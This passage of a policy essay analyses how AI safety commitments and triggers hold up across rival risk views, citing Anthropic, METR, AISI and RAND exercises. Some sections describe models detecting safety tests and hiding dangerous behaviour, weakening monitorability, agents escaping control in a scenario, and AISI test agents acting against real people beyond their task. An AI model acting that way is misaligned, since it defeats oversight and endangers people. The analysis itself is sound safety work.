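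Counting only severe harm can bring back the economists' problem, because people disagree about whether slowing down reduces severe harm. In Gan's scenario, reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if the safety research achieves nothing. Reserving that computing power delays the lab's stronger models, so the lab spends more time with dangerous ones it doesn't know how to control.

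A second invented example shows the effect. A developer can delay by up to 12 months. In one world, safety research works, and each month of delay lowers severe harm by 4 points, from 60 with no delay to a minimum of 12. In the other, careless rivals move ahead, and each month of delay raises severe harm by 4 points, starting from 24. If only severe harm counts, the best compromise is a 6-month delay, with a regret of 24 points in both worlds. The loss is then 200 percent above the best possible loss in the first world and 100 percent above in the second.

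If each month of delay also adds 2 points for lost benefits, the best compromise becomes 3 months and the regret falls to 18 points, which is 50 percent above the best possible loss in one world and 75 percent above it in the other. In the world where research works, stopping after 3 months instead of 12 still allows more severe harm, but people get the benefits nine months sooner. Levin and Williams found the same kind of offset when they counted output as well as inflation. As in their results, the improvement looks larger in percent than in points, partly because the best possible loss has gone up.

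However, counting more outcomes doesn't always lead to agreement. Suppose each month of delay lowered severe harm by 4 points in one world and by 1 point in the other. A committee that counted only severe harm would agree on the full 12 months. If it also counted 2 points of lost benefits per month, the best delay would still be 12 months in the first world, but zero in the second.

A narrow loss could leave no robust commitment, but only if a protection helps in some worlds and hurts in others. If the protection helps in every world, or hurts in every world, the narrow loss leads to the same extreme answer in all of them.

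### When the trigger fires late

So far, D's restrictions have always started on time. A late trigger would test its fault tolerance. The trigger could be late because nobody notices the acceleration in time, or because the company has reasons not to report it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic gave the second problem as one reason for changing its policy. Declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could have forced the company to adopt very costly protections or even pause, so it had an incentive not to do so.

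E is D plus a standing floor, meaning protections that apply at all times, whether or not a trigger has fired. Anthropic's current policy has something like a floor for chemical and biological weapons, since the company undertakes to maintain or improve its existing filters, access controls and security. The invented losses are:

| Commitment | Slow misuse | Slow misalignment | Fast misuse | Fast misalignment | Average |
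|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, on time | 20 | 25 | 40 | 60 | 36.25 |
| D, late | 22 | 30 | 55 | 85 | 48 |
| E, on time | 26 | 28 | 44 | 62 | 40 |
| E, late | 27 | 31 | 50 | 68 | 44 |

A late trigger raises D's average loss by 11.75 points, making it worse than even C, but raises E's by only 4. The floor raises the average loss by 3.75 points if the trigger fires on time and lowers it by 4 if the trigger fires late. With equal weights, E therefore beats D once the chance of a late trigger exceeds 3.75/(3.75 + 4), or about 48 percent.

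Nearly all the saving comes from the fast misalignment world, so the threshold depends on how likely that world is. If its probability is 10 percent, E beats D only when the chance of a late trigger is above about 75 percent. If its probability is 40 percent, the threshold is about 34 percent.

With equal weights, B's average loss is 38.75. That is lower than D's once the chance of a late trigger exceeds about 21 percent, and lower than E's even when the trigger always fires on time. A group that cares only about average loss therefore has no reason to choose E over B. This assumes that B always works as planned, but a review can fail too, especially if a model hides what it can do.

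The case for E is stronger if the group uses regret. If the group can't rule out a late trigger and won't assign it a probability, the largest regret is 37 for D, 25 for B and 20 for E. If it does assign one, E's largest regret is smaller than D's once that probability exceeds about 17 percent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to prioritize investments that are useful across scenarios, which is closer to the regret criterion than to the average.

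C also has a trigger, and a stop is the hardest response to declare, so C may be the most likely to start late. If a late start raised C's loss in the fast misalignment world from 48 to above 55, B would become the minimax choice.

### How far the results depend on the numbers

The example proves that a commitment can be the best compromise without being the best in any world. It can't show that graded restrictions really are such a commitment, and fairly small changes to the numbers alter the results:

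| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| D's loss in the fast misalignment world rises from 60 to more than 70 | B has the lowest average |
| C's loss in the slow misuse world rises from 50 to more than 55 | Minimax chooses B |
| Every commitment's loss in the fast misuse world rises by 20 | Minimax chooses D |
| Someone invents a commitment that loses only 30 in the fast misalignment world but 95 in the others | B has a smaller largest regret than D |

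The last two rows show the known weaknesses of minimax and regret. Adding 20 points to every commitment's loss gives no reason to prefer one over another, yet it changes the minimax choice from C to D. Adding the new commitment, which nobody would choose, raises D's regret in the fast misalignment world from 12 to 30.

D's lead on regret is more secure than its lead on the average. If any one of its losses rose by 12 points, D would still win on regret, but after a rise of just over 10 points it would no longer have the lowest average.

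A real committee would probably argue most about D's score of 60 in the fast misalignment world, which is based on the assumption that partial restrictions give partial protection. Someone who thinks a dangerous model will get around anything short of a full stop might score D at 85 even when the trigger fires on time. B would then beat D on both the average and regret. To settle this, the committee would need evidence on whether slowing AI research inside a company reduces the danger in proportion, or hardly at all until the research stops.

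## What if the rival views cannot be turned into numbers?

A critic could say that real scores for those commitments would be little better than the invented ones, and that AI differs from monetary policy in several ways.

### Arguments in place of data

Levin and Williams could check their models against decades of data on inflation, output and interest rates. Views of AI risk are mostly arguments about systems that don't exist yet, so there is little comparable data to check them against. If someone assigns a commitment a loss of 60 in the fast misalignment world, that number is a guess, even though it looks like a measurement.

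Part of the economists' method still works without the data. They worked out what certain rules would do in a backward-looking economy and found that some would badly damage it. People can use argument in the same way to work out what a safety commitment would do if a rival view were true. For example, they can see without estimating anything that a check before public release can't prevent harm during internal use.

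The economists could measure the size of each loss from their data, so they could distinguish a rule that was 20 percent worse than the best from one that was 600 percent worse. For AI, we can often tell in which direction a commitment fails, but rarely how badly.

### Failures that happen once

A central bank can correct a wrong interest rate at a later meeting, and the economists' loss function averages bad quarters with good ones, but an irreversible catastrophe may leave nobody to revise the rule.

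A commitment applies many times, because a company uses the same policy for each new model. If every release carries a 1 percent chance of irreversible disaster, 20 releases together carry about an 18 percent chance. The chance of getting through the whole series without a disaster is a reasonable measure of how well the policy works.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness developed over decades of practice. The worst AI failures could do too much harm, and leave too little time to respond, for people to learn from them that way. People would have to learn from near misses and rehearsals instead.

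### Losses with a cliff

Compromise rules work best when losses rise smoothly on either side of the best setting. Near a catastrophe, losses may instead jump at a threshold. Suppose that in one world, ten months of safety research prevents a disaster and anything less achieves nothing, while in another, delay only costs money. A five-month compromise would cost money in both worlds and fail to prevent the disaster in the first.

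Uncertainty about where a catastrophic threshold lies can also undermine cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute together to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they didn't know where the threshold was, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted everyone to cooperate.

Economists already reject any policy rule that makes the economy unstable in one model, however well it performs in others. An AI committee could similarly ask which commitments would remain safe under the widest range of assumptions about where the threshold for disaster lies. It would then need to know where each commitment fails, but not exactly how much loss the failure would cause.

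### Errors that every view shares

A rule can pass the test in every model and still fail because all the models leave out the same thing. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from 2007, when the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury both estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack.

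Lempert and colleagues at the research organization RAND varied that payment from 0 to 100 percent of uninsured losses and ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. The two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion at almost any payment above zero.

An AI committee can look for assumptions that its worlds share and vary them in the same way. For example, it might have assumed in all four worlds that a developer can still carry out the response once the trigger goes off. This finds only the errors that someone thinks to look for, and no method fully answers the objection.

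### Who describes the worst case?

Minimax gives a lot of influence to whoever describes the worst world. Someone who wants to halt AI can propose a world in which anything short of a halt kills everyone, and someone who wants no limits can propose one in which any delay lets a dictator take power permanently. If the committee accepts both worlds, every commitment has a catastrophic worst case, and minimax provides no way to choose among them.

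Regret doesn't help with these two worlds, because each is designed to make one choice look essential. The committee could instead count the worlds in which a commitment does acceptably well, so that one extreme world adds only one failure. But then an advocate could sway the count by adding ten slightly different versions of a favorite world.

Changing the formula therefore only changes how people can exploit it. The committee also needs a fair way to draw up the list. It could require anyone who proposes a world to explain how the harm would happen and what evidence would count against it.

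### Finding out where a plan fails

Lempert and colleagues use robust decision making, a method RAND researchers designed for deep uncertainty. Under deep uncertainty, people don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or the probabilities. The method starts with a plan and looks for futures in which it fails, whereas most planning fits a plan to a forecast.

The participants first agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. Analysts simulate the plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, then search the results for the conditions that best separate failures from successes. The participants revise the plan, weigh the trade-offs, and test it again.

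RAND did this with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on a 75 percent increase in groundwater use and a 600 percent increase in recycled water, and it did not account for climate change. The agency defined failure as a cost at least 20 percent above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of 200 futures.

The failures came from a combination of three of the six uncertain factors. Precipitation had to decrease by at least 10 percent, the share soaking into the ground had to drop by at least 3 percent, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected.

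The agency then considered a version with the same first steps, but in which it would check every five years whether the gap between supply and demand had grown past a preset limit. If it had, the agency would take further measures. This cut the failures to about 30. Adding every improvement on the list at the start would have removed nearly all of them, but would have been much harder to carry out. The agency chose the version with regular checks and added more recycling and more storage of water from wet years. This final plan failed in 25 futures.

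Lempert and colleagues report that the process helped win over even customers who doubted climate change. These customers could see what would make the plan fail without accepting a forecast. But if a plan fails in 25 of 200 futures, that doesn't mean it has a 12.5 percent risk of failure, because nobody knows how likely each future is.

### Deciding in advance when to change course

Marjolijn Haasnoot and other Dutch researchers developed a related method, adaptive policy pathways, and used the Rhine delta to illustrate it. For each measure, planners work out the conditions under which it would stop meeting its goal, called an adaptation tipping point. For example, a dike might be high enough until the sea rises half a meter. Planners then map the measures that could follow and the choices that would close off later options.

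Planners watch signposts, such as the sea level, and set a trigger value for each that leaves enough time to prepare the next measure. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) draws on a decade of studies that used this approach to plan for climate change.

Suppose the tipping point is at level *X* and the next measure takes *τ* months to prepare. If the signpost rises by *g* each month, the trigger should be at *X* − *gτ*. If the signpost doubles every *d* months, the trigger should be at *X*/2^(*τ*/*d*).

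If preparation takes six months and the signpost doubles every year, the trigger is at 71 percent of *X*. If the signpost doubles every month, the trigger is at less than 2 percent of *X*, a level it may already have passed. So in a very fast takeoff, planning to act later amounts to acting now. Flood planners usually have decades, and they can measure sea level far more reliably than anyone can measure a dangerous ability.

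### Where would one AI commitment fail?

A committee could use these ideas without assigning any losses or probabilities. In an invented example, a developer promises to test its strongest internal model every three months for a dangerous ability and to install strong protections once a test finds it.

The warning time, from when the ability appears to when it could first cause serious harm, may be 4, 8 or 16 months. The tests may miss the ability once, twice in a row or not at all. Installing the protections may take one month or four.

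In the worst case, the ability appears just after a test. The model then goes unprotected for 3 × (1 + missed tests) months, plus installation time. The commitment fails if this is longer than the warning time.

| Missed tests | Months to install | Longest time unprotected | 4 months' warning | 8 months' warning | 16 months' warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 months | Holds | Holds | Holds |
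| 0 | 4 | 7 months | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| 1 | 1 | 7 months | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| 1 | 4 | 10 months | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| 2 | 1 | 10 months | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| 2 | 4 | 13 months | Fails | Fails | Holds |

The commitment fails in 8 of the 18 futures. With 16 months' warning, it always holds. With 8 months, it can withstand one missed test or a slow installation, but it fails if both happen or if two tests are missed. With 4 months, it holds only if no test is missed and installation is not slow.

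The committee can now revise the promise. If the developer prepares the protections in advance, so that installation always takes one month, the failures drop from eight to six. Monthly tests alone cut them to three, and doing both eliminates them.

That last result depends on the example counting missed tests, which means that a developer that tests more often finds the ability sooner. But a model that can hide an ability for six months could hide it through six monthly tests as easily as through two quarterly ones. If the ability stays hidden for zero, three or six months however often the developer tests, the revised commitment fails in four futures, all with 4 months' warning.

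The committee could also add futures with only one month's warning. Every version of the promise fails in all of them, and only protections already in place would help.

An optimist who expects 16 months' warning and a pessimist who expects four can both accept the table. But the number of failures depends on which futures the committee includes, and the table leaves out the cost of testing every month. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full analysis of this kind for a real AI safety commitment, though researchers have tried parts of the approach.

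### A registry of if-then plans

Mengesha uses robust decision making to criticize AI companies' safety frameworks. The frameworks set triggers for one type of danger at a time, within one company. They don't cover a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biology laboratories, or a model that copies itself to outside machines but fails to improve itself. They also do little to prepare companies and governments to act together if prevention fails. Mengesha calls this weakness a "robustness gap".

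As a remedy, the paper proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.

The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts. For example, one company's plan might depend on a cloud provider cutting off a customer within an hour, while the provider's own plan allows a week for legal review.

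Organizations could put up a deposit that they would lose if they failed to act. Those with good plans might get access to public computing power or government contracts. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios, which partly addresses the problem of who describes the worst case.

Mengesha acknowledges that companies could still try to narrow the list of scenarios and that officials could try to expand it to gain power. Organizations might also file plans they can't or won't carry out. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test the registry. Even if everyone filed honestly, the registry could show only whether the plans fit together, not whether they would work.

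### Officials in simulated crises

Mengesha thinks a basic registry would also need regular crisis exercises, and RAND already runs some. In a "Day After AGI" exercise, 10 to 16 people spend two hours responding to a fictional AI crisis, often playing senior US officials. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Girven, who works on the program, says RAND ran 52 of these exercises with nine scenarios in about a year.

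*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario about uncertainty over the source of a danger. The 50 participants included 17 current or former government officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators trace it to AI agents that have escaped human control.

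The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to mobilize to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very hard.

The participants also identified "no-regret" measures, which they would take whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. But nobody had calculated the regret, and the participants said they needed better estimates of the economic and social side effects of emergency measures.

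*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of another scenario, in which China starts a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months and a US company then says it has already done so. Participants received the same briefing but disagreed about the main danger and the speed of events. Those who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up US progress or hinder China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought they had.

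*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. One key question was whether to restrict AI models or focus on particular threat actors. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help no matter who caused the outbreak.

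Other groups have run similar exercises. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) held sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which they describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 runs of the game *Intelligence Rising*. In those runs, AI races were destabilizing and international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks.

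These exercises can show when people's advice depends on their beliefs and what information they would want in a crisis, but not whether the advice would work. RAND's designers write the second stage in advance, so the exercises don't really test participants' first decisions. RAND may repeat the Robot Insurgency scenario with some capabilities already in place, such as a way to identify the attacker quickly, which would come closer to comparing strategies.

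### How fast should a safety funder spend?

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a funder that wants AGI to go well and can either save its money or spend it on research and on influence over AI developers. The probability of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra spending helps most in the middle of the curve and little at either end.

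The model has about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each estimate, "sometimes no more". With fixed inputs, the funder should usually spend between 5 and 35 percent of its capital a year in the 2020s, depending on when AGI arrives and how hard it is to make safe.

Cook later drew random values for nearly all the inputs and looked for a spending schedule that did well across them. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. The best two-stage schedule was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. The authors put actual spending at no more than 3 percent. Cook used few samples. They came from Cook's own probability distributions, so this search resembles the economists' weighted average more than minimax.

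A range can remain useful even when its central estimate turns out to be wrong. For one input, Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors had committed about $4 billion to AI safety, with a range of $1 billion to $15 billion. More than half of the wealth behind that estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed weeks later. If AI safety's share of the remaining wealth stayed the same, about $2 billion was left, which was half the original estimate but still within the range.

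Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, came closer to the economists' test of one rule in several models. Cook compares two forecasts, with median AGI dates of 2027 and 2039. If the earlier forecast is right, switching schedules can raise expected success by 40 percent for a funder that was nearly certain of the later one. Correcting the opposite mistake raises it by 20 percent. But the largest gains come when AGI is hard to make safe and the funder is wrongly confident in the earlier date, so neither mistake is always worse.

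Changing the funder's confidence in a forecast by less than 10 percentage points made little or no difference. The schedule is what the economists call fault tolerant for small errors in belief, but not for large ones.

Cook and Corlouer also estimate the value of a reliable trigger. If the funder learns from an alarm that AGI is six months away, and can spend a tenth of its money in that time, expected success is 36 percent higher than with no alarm. This figure is only a rough guide, because the model leaves out most false alarms and a reviewer found an apparent error in how it compares spending before and after the alarm.

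These results concern how fast to spend money. The model treats success as a single outcome, so it can't be used to compare protections against misuse with protections against misalignment. It also assumes the funder can't delay AGI, which many commitments would try to do.

### What is left of the economists' method

Without reliable loss estimates, a committee can't use small differences in average loss or regret to choose between commitments. But it can still rank two commitments if one does at least as well as the other in every world and better in at least one.

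Even without numbers, the committee can also test a commitment in scenarios it was not designed for. It can measure fault tolerance by counting how many things can go wrong before the commitment fails, though it still has to agree on what counts as failure.

The committee can't yet weight the rival views by their forecasting records, as Deák and colleagues did with economic models, because the records are too short. But some people who hold those views have made predictions that others can check. Kokotajlo and Erdil, for example, have said what they expect AI to be able to do in 2027. If the committee starts recording such forecasts now, it may later have some basis for giving one view more weight than another, at least on the speed of progress. It would learn much less about who is right about the risk of catastrophe from years in which no catastrophe happens.

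## Which triggers work under all the views?

Developers and governments mostly use six kinds of trigger: the computing power that goes into a model, the results of capability tests, the measured pace of progress, real incidents, a developer's failure to make a convincing safety argument, and a calendar date. These triggers differ in how early they fire and how much judgment they require, and each fails more easily under some threat models than others.

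### Compute thresholds and review dates

Computing power and calendar dates are the easiest triggers to measure because neither requires measuring danger directly. A developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before the run starts, so a compute threshold can trigger a commitment months before the model exists. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

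But the same ability takes less computing power every year. To illustrate a normal year of progress, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines a threefold increase in training compute with a threefold gain in efficiency, for a ninefold increase in effective compute. At that rate, if a model took 10²⁶ calculations to train, a developer could match it two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁵. If two normal years of progress happened in one while training compute still only tripled, effective compute would grow 81-fold, with efficiency accounting for a factor of 27. A fixed threshold would then become outdated three times as fast.

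Anthropic's recent progress is of this kind. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. A compute threshold can still determine which developers a rule covers, if officials keep lowering it, but it is a poor warning sign of a fast takeoff. It also catches large models that turn out to be harmless, which is a small burden if the response is a round of tests but a large one if the response is a halt.

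Developers also use effective compute to decide when to test. In its first safety framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase, and Anthropic chose a fourfold increase that October. A fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months if effective compute grows ninefold a year, and less than four months if it grows 81-fold. Tests therefore become more frequent when progress speeds up, though the developer has to estimate the efficiency gains correctly.

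A trigger based on a calendar date requires no estimate, and a model can't avoid setting it off. Anthropic promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Such reviews suit both slow worlds, but if effective compute grows 81-fold a year, it increases ninefold between reviews six months apart. Anthropic also promises an extra analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed, but this helps only if the company notices the greater risk.

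A false alarm here is a review that finds nothing, but it still takes up staff time. According to its changelog, Anthropic lengthened one of its testing intervals from three months to six in October 2024 because frequent rounds left teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods.

### Capability tests and biology

A capability test measures danger more directly. It can fire before release, or before internal use if the developer tests that early. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability and during development for those with "Critical" capability. Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to flag models that may reach one before the next round of testing.

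Tests that are easy to run soon stop being informative. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce published research from the original code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models scored about 20 percent on it in 2024 and saturated it fifteen months later. A saturated test can't distinguish a model that barely reaches the top score from a far more capable one.

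In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised stricter safeguards once a model could help people build biological weapons, and it expected the point when that happened to be fairly clear. In a February 2026 post on version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) instead describes a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick and easy tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high, because answering questions about biology is different from getting an experiment to work.

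Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, and still found the results ambiguous. It does not name the trial, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), published that month, fits the description. The study is close to the harmless substitute experiment that Karnofsky suggested. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with or without AI models, and gave both groups internet access. Together, the tasks resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code.

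Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also have been due to chance.

This result is somewhat reassuring about the models in the trial. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate, about ten people would have finished instead of five, and a trial of this size would usually fail to distinguish that from chance. The models also dated from mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results came out. Anthropic gives the same reason for finding such studies inconclusive.

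The best test of this trigger is therefore the slowest. A result that is six months late still applies to something close to the current models if takeoff is slow, but if takeoff is fast, it applies to a model that attackers no longer have any reason to use.

Anthropic resolved the ambiguity by acting as if a model might have crossed the threshold. It activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025 and later judged their burden on its operations reasonable. But it found that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act. An ambiguous trigger can therefore be good enough for one company's precautions without persuading others to act.

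Anthropic's higher biology threshold will be harder to test. It concerns new weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and depends on whether a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists. A trial with novices would provide little evidence about that.

### When the model suspects a test

Tests also depend on the model behaving as it would in real use. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are in a test and may then give the answers evaluators expect. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, gave alignment tests to an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model almost always considered that it might be in a test.

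AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as part of a wider decline in people's ability to track what AI agents do. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), finds that some of the properties oversight depends on are weakening faster than AISI expected.

A clean test result can be weaker evidence of safety if the model is able to recognize the test. Suppose that before testing, a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. The test exposes a dangerous model 90 percent of the time, unless the model recognizes the test and hides its behavior. A harmless model always passes.

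| How often a dangerous model recognizes the test and hides | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|
| Never | 2.4% |
| Half the time | 12% |
| 95% of the time | 19% |

In the last row, the developer has learned almost nothing from the test. Repeating it won't help if the model detects the same sign of testing each time. A bad result is still informative, so test detection mostly causes a trigger not to fire when it should.

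A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't prove that it is hiding anything. An honest model may notice a test and behave as it always does. A model that suspects a test everywhere, including in real use, may also behave the same everywhere. Test results mislead when a model can tell tests from real use and acts differently in each, so evaluators need to know how often it suspects a test during ordinary work. Even a model that is usually unsure might act differently if it found convincing evidence that nobody was testing it.

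OpenAI therefore also monitors its models during training and internal use, and has AI agents look for misbehavior. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. Test recognition does the most damage in the fast misalignment world, where the developer has few other sources of evidence and little time to collect them. Compute thresholds and review dates don't depend on how the model behaves, though the outcome of a review may.

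### How Anthropic's research threshold changed

A trigger based on the pace of progress fires when AI starts to speed up AI research, because other dangers could then arrive quickly. It does not require evidence that a model has done anything dangerous. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes an indicator of this kind, which is met if AI cuts the time for a generation of improvement to a fifth of what it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework referred to a substantial acceleration without giving a number.

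Anthropic has revised its version repeatedly. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the original definition, and *Autonomy Threat Models* summarizes the April 2026 version.

| Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or AI that caused "dramatic acceleration", meaning two average years of 2018–2024 progress in one year |
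| March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate levels with separate safeguards |
| April 2026 | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a dramatic acceleration, such as a doubled pace, caused by automated research |
| July 2026 | As in April, with stricter conditions on what counts as acceleration |

The 2024 version measured progress by the effective compute of the world's most capable model. Anthropic estimated that it had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years' progress in one meant growth of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. The current version has no such number. For its threshold to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the progress it would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. Automated research must be a plausible cause of much of the increase,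 and the trend must seem likely to speed progress up further.

Anthropic added the last condition in July. Under it, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if ideas became much harder to find and AI only made up the difference, keeping progress at its old pace. This holds even if progress would have nearly stopped without AI. Anthropic reasons that the two effects could keep cancelling out. That makes sense for a trigger meant to catch runaway progress, but it makes the trigger a poor one for the slow misalignment world, where AI could take over most of the research, and gain many chances to sabotage it, without changing the pace.

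Developers also detect a faster pace only after a delay. Suppose a developer measures average progress over the past 12 months, and the true pace suddenly doubles. After *t* months at the new pace, the measured pace is 1 + *t*/12 times the old one. It reaches 1.5 times the old pace after six months and doubles only after a full year, by which time the developer has made two years' progress at the old pace. A shorter window reacts sooner, but a single unusually good model can set off the trigger.

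### From "less than 2" to "met"

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up in its research at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version. Its best estimate there was slightly under 2, and it suspected that even this was too high, but it accepted that the true figure could plausibly be above 2.

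METR read the private version and published two reports on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

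The other report, METR's assessment, led Cotra to estimate a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The team did not try the unreleased models itself.

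The public part of the estimate rests on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
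| Estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the possibility that Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Its evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, so it doesn't show how well the speed-up carries over to open-ended work.

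Mowshowitz reports that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the benchmark estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Readers can't check the rest of METR's case because Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress, the forecasts for future models and the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

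Anthropic's filings as it prepared to sell shares show how its position changed. On October 26 it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet its threshold. On November 9 it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold, though it was uncertain. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than what it had observed from current ones.

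The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other a trend. But there was no clear moment when the trigger was met. Cotra thought on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and METR's researchers could not determine whether it had done so by July. The estimate was about 2, the threshold was exactly 2, and the plausible range was 1.3 to 3, so more analysis of the same data was unlikely to settle the question.

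Using expectations at least let Anthropic act without waiting for a full year of doubled progress. Zinner thinks this is sensible when much of the evidence describes research that has already happened. But outsiders can't see the forecast. The filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects or when.

### Real incidents

Incidents are the hardest evidence to dismiss, but they usually come later than other evidence. After the security breaches of summer 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This change did not require any test result to reach a set level.

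AISI responded more forcefully after AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and set three conditions for resuming: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. AISI had met the conditions by around the start of October and resumed most testing.

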